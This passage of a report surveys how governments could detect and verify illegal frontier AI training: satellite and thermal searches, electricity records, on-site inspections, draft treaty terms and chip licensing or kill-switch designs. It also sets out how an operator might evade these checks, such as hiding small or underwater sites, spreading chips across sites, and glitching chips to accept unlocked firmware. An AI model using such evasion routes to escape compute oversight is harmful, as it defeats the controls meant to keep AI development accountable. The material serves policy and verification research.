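A 10-megawatt data center's cooling equipment looks out of place on a building its size. The chips fit in about 2,000 square meters, but only 3 percent of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is a useful clue. At 1 megawatt, the chillers could belong to a hospital. At 0.1 megawatts, the whole facility fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43 percent of US commercial buildings. Each of the 100 scattered sites in the fourth test case is this size.

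The counts in the last column come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who were 70 percent confident in their range for sites above 10 megawatts. They thought the range was probably too low because it missed Chinese facilities and data centers that companies run for themselves. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) later identified 403 very large data centers in the United States alone, with an average capacity of 40 megawatts. Most data centers do little AI work, so even with a complete map, officials would have to rule out hundreds of lawful sites.

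The smallest data center that satellites can find will also hold more computing power as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6-fold a year in computation per watt. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 41,000 in three years without a larger cooling plant.

### How well do satellite searches work?

The main evidence for a detection limit near 10 megawatts comes from a program Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

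The pattern fits what is known about cooling equipment, but four sites are too few to establish a limit. A program that recognized half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. False alarms would add up, as with workload classifiers. A program that wrongly flagged one building in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false alarms in a search of a million buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit depends on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

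The Federation of American Scientists is more skeptical. It argues in a report that even very large data centers may look too generic for analysts to find without already knowing roughly where they are, and it calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present". Searching a whole country is also much harder than sorting a set of images. High-resolution images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so covering Texas once would cost at least $10 million. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite have a resolution of 10 meters, so a 2,000-square-meter building takes up only about 20 pixels.

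Epoch AI's catalog of frontier data centers shows how much a small team can find with public information. In November 2025 it covered an estimated 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put the figure at 46 percent, with a 90 percent chance that the true share was between 30 and 79 percent. The catalog now contains 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. The sites average 157 megawatts, more than 15 times the power of the hidden facility in the third test case.

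The other 54 percent is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. It notes that many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. But its successes don't show that it could find a secret site, because its searches usually start with a news story, a company announcement or a permit. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for buildings like an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. An operator trying to hide would avoid announcements and could leave AI out of its permit applications.

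Some lawful designs are also hard to recognize. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

### Looking for heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) calls infrared imaging particularly promising, arguing that this heat is difficult to mask. A 10-megawatt facility in a 2,000-square-meter building gives off 5,000 watts per square meter, about five times the power of direct midday sunlight. Inside a 50,000-square-meter factory, the same equipment would average 200 watts per square meter, although the cooling outlets would still be hot.

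Thermal satellites now capture much finer detail. The building would fill about a fifth of one pixel in a thermal image from Landsat-8, whose pixels are 100 meters wide. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 meters, so the building would cover about 160 pixels. That is enough to see which cooling units are running, and repeated images could show whether a supposedly empty warehouse operates day and night.

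A thermal image can't show what the machines are computing. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) demonstrated its technology with an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that clearly showed the cooling systems and substations. An AI data center would produce many of the same hot spots. No published test appears to have measured how reliably thermal images distinguish AI sites from other industry.

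American officials have considerable freedom to inspect industrial sites from the air. In 1986 the Supreme Court allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to photograph a Dow chemical plant from a plane without a warrant. In 2001 it ruled that police generally need a warrant to use a thermal imager on a private home, but warehouses have less protection than homes.

### Why electricity bills don't single out AI

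A cluster that trains a model around the clock uses nearly as much power at night as during the day, unlike most offices and shops. An analyst with access to utility records could look for large, steady loads at addresses with no known data center. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* proposed this kind of monitoring, using either grid sensors or records obtained through espionage.

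Many other customers have flat loads. Koopmanschap and Barten list aluminum smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories, as well as large hospital and university campuses. Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match, since they also run racks of computers continuously. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 of them with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The average mine could draw 75 megawatts, more than seven times as much as the hidden facility.

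More detailed data would help only up to a point. Utility meters typically record consumption every 15 minutes or every hour, so they can't show the once-a-second power swings of a training run. They can show which customers have a flat load, giving officials a list of addresses to check against business licenses, chip purchases and satellite images. At 1 megawatt, that list would include cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges, and at 0.1 megawatts, the United States has millions of customers of a similar size.

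### Who can obtain the records

In the United States, investigators can subpoena a utility's records on a particular customer. Drug agents have long used these records to find indoor marijuana farms, and in 2012 a federal appeals court upheld a subpoena to an Alaska utility for records on three customers. That subpoena was based on drug law, so an agency enforcing a training law would need a similar power or a criminal investigation. It would also need to know which customer to ask about, which it wouldn't when searching for unknown sites.

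EIA may soon collect information on whole groups of data centers. In March 2026, it began voluntary pilot surveys of 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA 2026). In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA's administrator described the pilots as a necessary step toward a mandatory national survey and said they would cover electricity generated on site. The agency formally proposed the annual survey on November 27. It would cover data centers of at least 1 megawatt and have about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Comments are open until January 26, 2027.

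A survey with a 1-megawatt threshold would easily include the hidden facility. Its operator wouldn't volunteer an answer, but officials could compare the responses with utilities' lists of large customers and ask about any that were missing. The survey's confidentiality terms would determine whether officials could use the answers to enforce a training law. If EIA collects the data under the main federal law on confidential statistics, other agencies can't use a company's answers against it without its consent.

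The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a registry of customers that use at least 50 megawatts in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, according to the Taiwanese outlet SunMedia's *US Plans Survey of Data Center Electricity Use* (2026). The registry is meant to protect the grid from overload. It would include the lab in the first test case, whose location officials already know, but not a 10-megawatt site.

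The European Union already has a lower threshold. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use every year, and exempts those that serve only defense or civil protection. The European Commission keeps the reports in a database and publishes only combined figures. An operator of about 500 H100s would have to report, although the required data concern energy efficiency and don't include training runs.

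Two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, deliver most of China's electricity. The country's 2021 Data Security Law requires organizations to cooperate when police or state security agencies request data for a criminal investigation or to protect national security. Chinese officials could therefore probably assemble a national list of sites with large, steady power use faster than American or European officials could. No regulator in China, the United States or Europe appears to use electricity records to look for unauthorized AI training.

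### What a determined operator can hide

The detection limits above all assume that the operator isn't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an operator could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider this difficult at the upper end. They rate satellite surveillance as partly effective against a concealed site of 100,000 and ineffective against one of 10,000.

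Hiding one sign of a data center often creates another. An operator that generates its own electricity disappears from utility records but needs generators and fuel. Photographs taken from a chartered plane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site, where the company had permission for 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. Governments have power sources that are harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to generate tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

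An underwater site shows how much concealment can cost. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, drawing 150 to 200 megawatts. They estimated how much it would warm the water with

temperature rise = heat released per second ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × cluster width × depth of mixing).

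A data center releasing 200 megawatts of heat into the sea would warm the water by about 0.3°C, assuming the heat mixes into a current 100 meters wide and 10 meters deep that moves at 0.17 meters per second. A satellite would probably miss this because it is within the sea's natural variation. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away, but ships and wind farms hum at the same frequencies.

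Building and repairing the site would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the necessary power cables. Satellites can track all of these ships. Maintenance may be the biggest obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Many repairs require a technician to reach the equipment.

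Teague and colleagues therefore consider mines and ordinary industrial buildings more likely hiding places. Deliveries and staff attract little attention at a factory, and technicians can fix the machines. Such a site may be easier to detect once it is running, but it avoids the conspicuous construction work that a site at sea requires. Seismic sensors can help detect underground sites, but only if investigators already know where to put them.

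### How large could a hidden cluster be?

Chip production sets a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed to China without a specific owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could then contain at most about a million chips.

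This limit is too high to reassure an enforcer. At 40 percent utilization, a million H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about three days. The limit also excludes traceable chips that their recorded owners have secretly moved.

Power demand limits how many chips an undeclared data center could realistically hold. A million H100s in one place would need at least a gigawatt, about as much as the largest data center in Epoch AI's catalog, and such a site would be extremely hard to hide. The more plausible risk is that someone divides the missing chips among many sites of 10 megawatts or less.

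### What intelligence agencies can add

Public researchers mostly work with commercial images and published documents. Scher and Thiergart list other methods available to governments, including spies, intercepted communications, hacking, financial intelligence and sensors that detect underground construction. Agencies could also watch the few hundred to few thousand people with the skills to contribute to frontier AI or chip production. This could reveal clues that satellites would miss, such as several leading engineers who stop publishing and move to the same remote town.

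The history of arms control is somewhat encouraging. The first few nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied entirely on satellites, radar and other national surveillance, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). But data centers look much more like ordinary commercial property than missile silos and nuclear test sites do. Baker and colleagues include intelligence work among their six main ways of verifying an AI agreement, though they consider its effectiveness unclear, and they treat satellite images only as a supplement.

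Combining methods helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose satellite images flag 2 percent of 100,000 industrial buildings and power records flag 5 percent. If the errors were unrelated, only about 100 buildings would appear on both lists, few enough to investigate individually. But the lists would overlap more than that, because some buildings, such as cold-storage warehouses, have both the large cooling units and the steady power use of a data center. Chip sales records or an employee's tip would narrow the search further, since a cold-storage company has no reason to buy AI servers.

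A country enforcing its own law can't use all of these methods freely. US rules restrict intelligence collection on Americans, and prosecutors may be unable to present classified evidence without revealing how an agency got it. Investigators would therefore use intelligence mainly as a lead, and would need evidence they could show a judge to get a warrant to search the building.

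## Inspections inside data centers

A warrant or a treaty can give inspectors access to a data center, where they have to establish how many chips it holds and what the chips have been used for. Inspections cost more than location pings per diverted chip found, but inspectors can also enter locked rooms and read logs. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately, while most other ways of verifying an AI agreement need years of development. They expect physical access to make up for much of the missing technology.

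### What inspectors would do

Inspectors would begin with the owner's chip list and floor plans. They would count the servers, open some at random to compare the chips' serial numbers with the list, and verify those chips' identities using their built-in keys.

Inspectors would look for undeclared rooms by measuring the building against its plans and following the power cables and cooling pipes. They could also check the electricity supply. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 100 megawatts, so if the substation's meter shows 115, the operator would have to explain the other 15. The extra power might be going to ordinary servers or to a second cluster of 15,000 chips.

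Inspectors would next find out how the operator used the chips. Large clusters run scheduling software that records each job, the chips it used and how long it took. Inspectors would compare these logs with the lab's declarations and bills, and question technicians separately about anything that didn't match. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff.

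Inspectors who still had doubts could attach and seal their own power probes or network taps, or ask the operator to re-run part of a job under supervision. A re-run requires access to code, data and weights, which counting chips does not, so a regulator could count chips everywhere and reserve re-runs for suspicious sites.

### How many chips should they check?

Suppose 1 percent of a site's chips are missing or swapped for something else. As with false traffic records, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one problem is

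1 − 0.99^*n*.

For 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.049, or about 95 percent. The result hardly depends on the site's size. If each check takes ten minutes, five inspectors can finish in ten hours.

At the lab in the first test case, 1 percent of the chips is 1,000, enough to complete a 10^24 FLOP run elsewhere in 29 days. Much smaller losses are hard to find by sampling. Inspectors would have to check about 17,000 chips to have a 95 percent chance of noticing 16 missing among 100,000.

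Inspectors should also pick the chips from different servers. Suppose the operator has removed 125 complete servers, containing 1,000 chips in total. A team that saves time by checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers will examine 304 chips but have only a 32 percent chance of choosing a missing server.

A chip may be missing because it failed or was sent for repair, so its absence doesn't prove a violation. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make these excuses harder to use by counting broken chips as working until officials certified their destruction, and by requiring owners to give 14 days' notice before moving any chip.

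### Who may enter a data center today?

No authority appears to have a routine right to enter a data center to check for AI training, though several authorities have similar powers. Nvidia has promised to check its customers' sites, but only as a seller.

The United States inspects mostly abroad. Export control officers from the Bureau of Industry and Security carry out end-use checks, visiting foreign buyers to confirm that American goods are where they should be and that the buyers are using them as promised. The agency completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. Officers stationed at embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of all the checks, and there were only 11 such officers in 2025, according to the findings of a House bill on congress.wiki. Each officer therefore averaged nearly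 150 checks in a year, and the checks cover all controlled goods, not just AI chips.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) checks very few exports after they reach China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 post-shipment checks in fiscal year 2024 against about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong, or roughly one in 10,000. Of the 642 checks BIS opened over five years, 23 never took place, and managers learned of this only from the auditors. In another 13 cases, officers reported unsatisfactory results but staff had not put the Chinese companies on a watch list.

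BIS officers can't force their way into a data center. If a company or its government restricts access, BIS rates the check "unverified" and can make future purchases harder for that company. This gives BIS leverage only over buyers that need more American chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in fiscal year 2024, according to the GAO, Congress's auditing agency. Its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) sought to roughly double the bureau's spending on national security work, including end-use checks. A House bill would post at least 20 officers abroad, according to a summary on congress.wiki (2025), but the bill does not appear to have become law.

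The EU's AI Office has more power to examine models than to inspect buildings. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate a model through its programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. The provisions granting these powers do not mention entering premises.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the AI Office an indirect route to inspections. When a company builds a product such as a chatbot on its own model, Article 75 gives the office the powers of a market surveillance authority over that product, which under EU law include unannounced visits to business premises. But the inspectors would be there to check the product's compliance, and it is doubtful whether they could use the visit to investigate a model the company had never released.

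In the United States, a regulator would usually need a warrant to inspect a data center. In the leading case, *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that a workplace-safety inspector needed one to enter the nonpublic area of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business. But the Court also made these administrative warrants fairly easy to get. A regulator needs no evidence of a violation if it chose the site under a general plan based on neutral criteria, and a judge can issue the warrant without alerting the owner. A training law could therefore have inspectors visit 20 sites a year, drawn at random from all those with more than 10,000 chips.

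The court lets officials inspect a few closely regulated industries without a warrant if the statute properly limits when, where and how they do so. By 2015 it had recognized only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. That year it refused to add hotels, even though they needed licenses. Data centers probably wouldn't qualify today, and a new licensing law might not change that by itself.

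A permit could require its holder to accept inspections. That condition would cover the lab in the first test case but not the operator of the hidden facility, who would never apply for a permit. Investigators would need an ordinary search warrant based on probable cause to search that building for evidence of a crime.

China may come closest to giving authorities a routine right to enter data centers. Rules from 2018 let police enter the machine rooms of internet data centers, question managers and copy records. But the rules concern cybersecurity, and no published provision requires police to look for training runs.

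### What nuclear and chemical inspectors have achieved

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Its inspectors use over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate and gives members a stronger power, the right to demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The other member has no right to refuse.

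| Inspection | Notice |
|---|---|
| Nuclear, routine | 24 hours for the most sensitive material and a week for most other material; some visits without notice |
| Nuclear, wider access under a 1997 protocol | 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site that inspectors are already visiting |
| Chemical, challenge | 12 hours before inspectors reach the country, then up to 108 hours before they enter the site |
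| Draft AI treaty, challenge | 24 hours |

An operator could not remove 100,000 chips unnoticed in 24 hours, but could easily get rid of a model in that time. The 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-weight model would take less than half an hour to send over a 10-gigabit connection, and the operator could then erase the originals. Inspectors would need to install logging devices before they suspected anything, because software leaves no residue like the particles that inspectors can often detect years after nuclear work.

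Inspectors can miss violations if they have access only to declared places. Before the 1991 Gulf War, nuclear inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities at Tuwaitha while Iraq pursued a secret weapons program, partly in other buildings at the same site. The 1997 protocol widened inspectors' access largely in response.

Inspectors did detect cheating in North Korea. Their analysis of samples in 1992 indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments already had good evidence but could not agree on a response that worked, so more accurate instruments would not have helped.

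Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have confirmed the destruction of most of the 97 former production facilities that members declared. But Scher notes that no country has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection. None did so over Syria, even though the convention's investigators concluded that Syrian forces used sarin and chlorine in 2017, four years after Syria joined. A government that demands an inspection risks retaliation, and embarrassment if inspectors find nothing. The same reluctance to demand inspections could weaken an AI treaty.

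Domestic regulators could follow an easier model, which is to station inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant since 1978, normally two per plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without federal inspectors present. Placing two inspectors at each of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's catalog of frontier data centers would take 192 people. They would notice a new cluster being built or a hall that had closed to visitors, which an annual visit might miss.

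### An AI treaty with its own inspectors

Scher and colleagues propose requiring countries to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days. Inspectors should be able to reach these facilities within 12 hours from an international airport. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Each country would update its list of clusters every 90 days.

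The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site before they started. The inspectors would review the code and data to make sure the developer used only approved techniques, and either side could refuse. If inspectors couldn't confirm what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

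A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would give inspectors a heavy workload, because 16 H100s can reach it in only about a week. Agora, the volunteer project that trained a modest model mostly on consumer graphics cards, would have needed approval from both governments. A treaty that covered only runs of at least 10^25 FLOP would need far fewer inspectors, though the drafters of the lower threshold would object that better algorithms could soon make smaller runs dangerous.

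The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country for suspected violations. While inspectors waited for access, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. At 20 inspections a year, visiting all 100 sites in the scattered run would take five years, and the first visit would warn the operator while the other 99 sites remained uninspected.

A more serious weakness of the draft AI treaty is that an inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's Executive Council votes to stop it. The draft AI treaty partly compensates by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations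 and giving them all the data that its technical body collects.

### Six ways to verify compliance

Baker and colleagues aim to cover only clusters with thousands of high-end chips running for months. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check an entire agreement. Using several layers would provide backup if one failed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
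|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own activity for confidential analysis | Today's chips may be too easy to hack |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power and similar measurements, combined with partial re-runs | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
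| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations | Accomplices may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The first three layers all depend on people at the site, though inspectors are not a separate layer. Someone has to install the taps and sensors and keep them physically secure. Even security features inside the chips would need random inspections unless they were impossible to tamper with.

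The overall system would be only as effective as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites, but intelligence agencies find only 30 percent of hidden sites. A violator who can use either will hide and face a 30 percent chance of detection. More inspectors at declared sites would barely change that figure, so at some point the money would be better spent searching for undeclared chips.

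### Secrecy, espionage and sovereignty

AI developers have good reason to worry about theft by inspectors, because a model's weights fit on a few drives. The risk is small when inspectors only count chips, but large when they read code or rerun a computing job.

Inspectors could test a model without seeing it by using confidential computing, a security feature in recent chips. Both sides approve a program, and the chip runs it on encrypted data and reveals only the result, which could be as little as "pass" or "fail". According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute used this method in a pilot safety evaluation with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it would withstand every government's hackers. The board's alternative is a neutral data center that rival countries build and guard together, where inspectors could rerun sensitive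 computing jobs. That would be safer, but it would require more cooperation than the rivals have now.

The fear of espionage has a precedent. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The draft treaty would require the inspected country to approve each member of a challenge team, and it would forbid inspectors to remove data or storage devices from training sites. These rules can prevent inspectors from stealing a model, but an engineer on the team could still remember how a rival lays out its network. But governments have accepted comparable risks before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

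Inspections are hardest to reconcile with sovereignty at military and intelligence sites. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors there, and they acknowledge that this unequal treatment could make the treaty look unfair. Limiting access would also weaken inspection where a government would most likely hide a forbidden training run. For searches elsewhere, Scher suggests warrants from an international judge whom the host country has agreed to in advance. This would reduce the risk of local officials warning the target, but the host's police would still control entry to the site.

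Sovereignty is less of a problem for a national regulator, because its country's courts can order a company to admit inspectors. The regulator can also vet its inspectors and prosecute any who leak information. Companies would still worry about trade secrets, especially with resident inspectors, who might later work for a competitor.

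## Chips that stop working without authorization

Inspectors can stop a forbidden training run only at a site they can enter. Some researchers want to build part of that control into the chips, so that a chip would not work, wherever it is, unless its owner has permission. No data-center AI chip on sale in December 2026 appears to have such a lock.

People use the term "kill switch" for at least three designs. A remote off switch disables a chip when the chip receives a shutdown command. A renewable license lets a chip run for a limited time, and the chip stops if the owner doesn't renew it. A rule-enforcing chip checks each job and blocks any that break its rules, such as a limit on how many chips can be linked together.

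| Design | When the chip stops | Works without a network connection | Can tell training from other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote off switch | A shutdown command arrives | No | No |
| Renewable license | The license runs out | Yes | No |
| Rule-enforcing chip | A job breaks a rule | Yes | In principle |

A remote off switch is of little use against smugglers. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) points out that nobody can reliably send a command to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. Petrie therefore proposes renewable licenses. A chip with such a license stops working unless it receives a renewal.

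### How a license runs out

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives a detailed design for this method, known as offline licensing. A license here is a small computer file. The regulator signs it with a secret key, and each chip holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. Each chip also has an ID that its owner can't easily change. The system works as follows:

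1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's ID, by email if necessary, so the chip itself can stay offline.
2. The regulator signs a license containing that ID, a license number and an allowance, such as 10^15 clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock).
3. The chip checks the signature and the ID, and makes sure that the license number is higher than any it has used before.
4. The chip permanently records the number and adds the allowance to a counter.
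5. The counter falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and refuses all computation until it gets a new license.

At about 1.7 billion cycles per second, a license for 10^15 cycles lasts 6.8 days. The 293-day run in the hidden facility would need about 43 licenses for each of its 10,000 chips, and the regulator could refuse any of them.

Chips may have too little permanent memory for such frequent renewals. Petrie estimates that an existing chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for recording used licenses. With 40 bits and a five-year life, each license would have to last about 46 days, so the lab in the first test case could finish its 29-day run on a license it already had. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number for each request and accept only a license that contains it. This method needs no permanent record, but the owner must request a new license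 whenever the chip restarts.

### Chips that check the job

A license based on clock cycles can't distinguish running a chatbot from a forbidden training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys other quantities a chip could count, including arithmetic operations, memory transfers and data sent to other chips. A chip that uses up its allowance could also slow down or lose one function instead of stopping completely. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying licenses, but its system doesn't have to withstand a billion-dollar effort to break it.

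*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious proposal, called flexHEG. A flexHEG adds a second processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all data going in and out. A sealed enclosure protects both. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

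The second processors on different chips could exchange encrypted records and jointly prove that a model took less than, say, 10^25 FLOP to train, without revealing the exact total or the developer's code. They could also enforce the limit by stopping the training run there unless the developer has a license. Another rule could cap the number of chips in a cluster, although developers could partly get around the cap by training over slower links between clusters.

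FlexHEG could in principle stop the undeclared job in the first test case while the lab's lawful work continued. The rule it enforces would have to describe the forbidden job in technical terms, and an amount of training is easier to describe that way than a purpose. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a chip can't detect whether a user searching for software flaws wants to repair them or exploit them.

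The design also includes a form of renewable license. For example, each device could require an update every three months to its firmware, the low-level code that runs its components. If the update didn't arrive, the device would block its AI chip.

### How long would it take?

Nvidia's H100 may already have most of the features that offline licensing needs. According to Petrie, who cites its product documentation, the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and prevents a return to older versions. In 2024 he estimated that a firmware lock could reach new and existing chips within 12 months at best. No company appears to have released one since. Only Nvidia can sign new firmware for its chips, and it opposes the idea.

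*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares four places to put flexHEG functions. The table combines its analysis with the firmware estimate and Scher and Thiergart's estimate for an added device.

| Location | Estimated time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the server | Among the fastest options | Relies on the server's existing security |
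| Firmware on existing chips | 12 months at best | Physical attacks as the chip starts |
| Device added to existing servers | Under two years to design and test one version | Easier to separate from the AI chip |
| New chip or circuit board | 1 to 4 years to change all leading designs | Doesn't cover older chips |

New silicon would take even longer to have its full effect, because developers would keep using older chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that those chips would stay useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started at the beginning of 2027, unlocked chips would remain useful until sometime between late 2030 and late 2034.

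Manufacturers also have commercial reasons to delay. Baker and colleagues note that Nvidia's leading chips lack a region devoted exclusively to security, which many experts they interviewed wanted. Tighter security can reduce performance or postpone a product's release, and one expert said it was very difficult to persuade hardware companies to accept these drawbacks.

### Prototypes in 2026

The closest working prototype comes from embedded computing. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a gate placed in front of an AI accelerator on a small reprogrammable chip. A separate authority approves each job, and the gate releases it only once. While the chip ran a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and refused all 14,700 altered or repeated ones. It added about ten microseconds to the start of each job. El-Hadedy built it to contain faulty or hijacked software, and the design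 assumes that nobody attacks the hardware, which an owner evading a training law might do.

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, adds a remote off switch to the chip-design code of two experimental graphics processors. The switch checks that a shutdown command is genuine and rejects repeats of old commands. Its security circuit would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area, but the thesis doesn't show how well a finished chip would resist its owner's attempts to disable the switch.

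Commercial security features are also improving. Nvidia's earlier version of confidential computing did not support jobs spanning several GPUs, a limit that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes as central. The Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, extends this protection across 72 GPUs, according to VentureBeat. A frontier training run needs thousands of GPUs, and no published test appears to have used the feature to enforce a limit on training.

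### Can an owner break the lock?

The easiest way to avoid a lock is to use chips that were sold without one. A government could require owners to install the new firmware, or a manufacturer could make installation a condition of the warranty. This might work for a known lab, but the operator of the hidden facility has no more reason to install a lock than to install location software. O'Gara and colleagues warn that every year of delay adds to the stock of chips without a lock.

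An owner can also attack the hardware. Petrie and Aarne say that briefly disturbing an unprotected chip's power supply as it starts can make it accept unauthorized firmware. The attacker has to repeat this for thousands of chips, so cost matters as much as feasibility. The hidden facility's chips cost about $500 million installed. Unlocking them at an assumed $1,000 each would add only $10 million, while $50,000 each would double the total cost.

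Petrie's 2025 design tries to raise that cost by scattering thousands of small locks across each chip. Each one controls an essential function, such as routing data, and checks its own licenses. At about 40,000 transistors per lock, 10,000 of them would use 0.5 percent of the transistors in an H100. If an attacker had to defeat every lock and had a 99.9 percent chance of success with each, the chance of defeating all 10,000 would be

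0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. This assumes that the attempts are independent. A flaw that all the locks share could open them all at once, so Petrie suggests putting several different designs on each chip.

FlexHEG's sealed enclosure has to detect tampering reliably. *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches* argues that this is harder than making a chip destroy itself. If each device in a cluster of 100,000 wrongly detected tampering once a century, there would be 1,000 false alarms a year, and destroying a $25,000 chip each time would cost $25 million a year. The enclosure must also let out hundreds of watts of heat without giving an attacker a way in.

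A less drastic enclosure would only leave visible signs of tampering. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for verification, because a company that wants to appear compliant can't risk an inspector finding thousands of broken seals. Such an enclosure wouldn't deter an operator that has decided to defy the government openly.

### What if someone steals the signing key?

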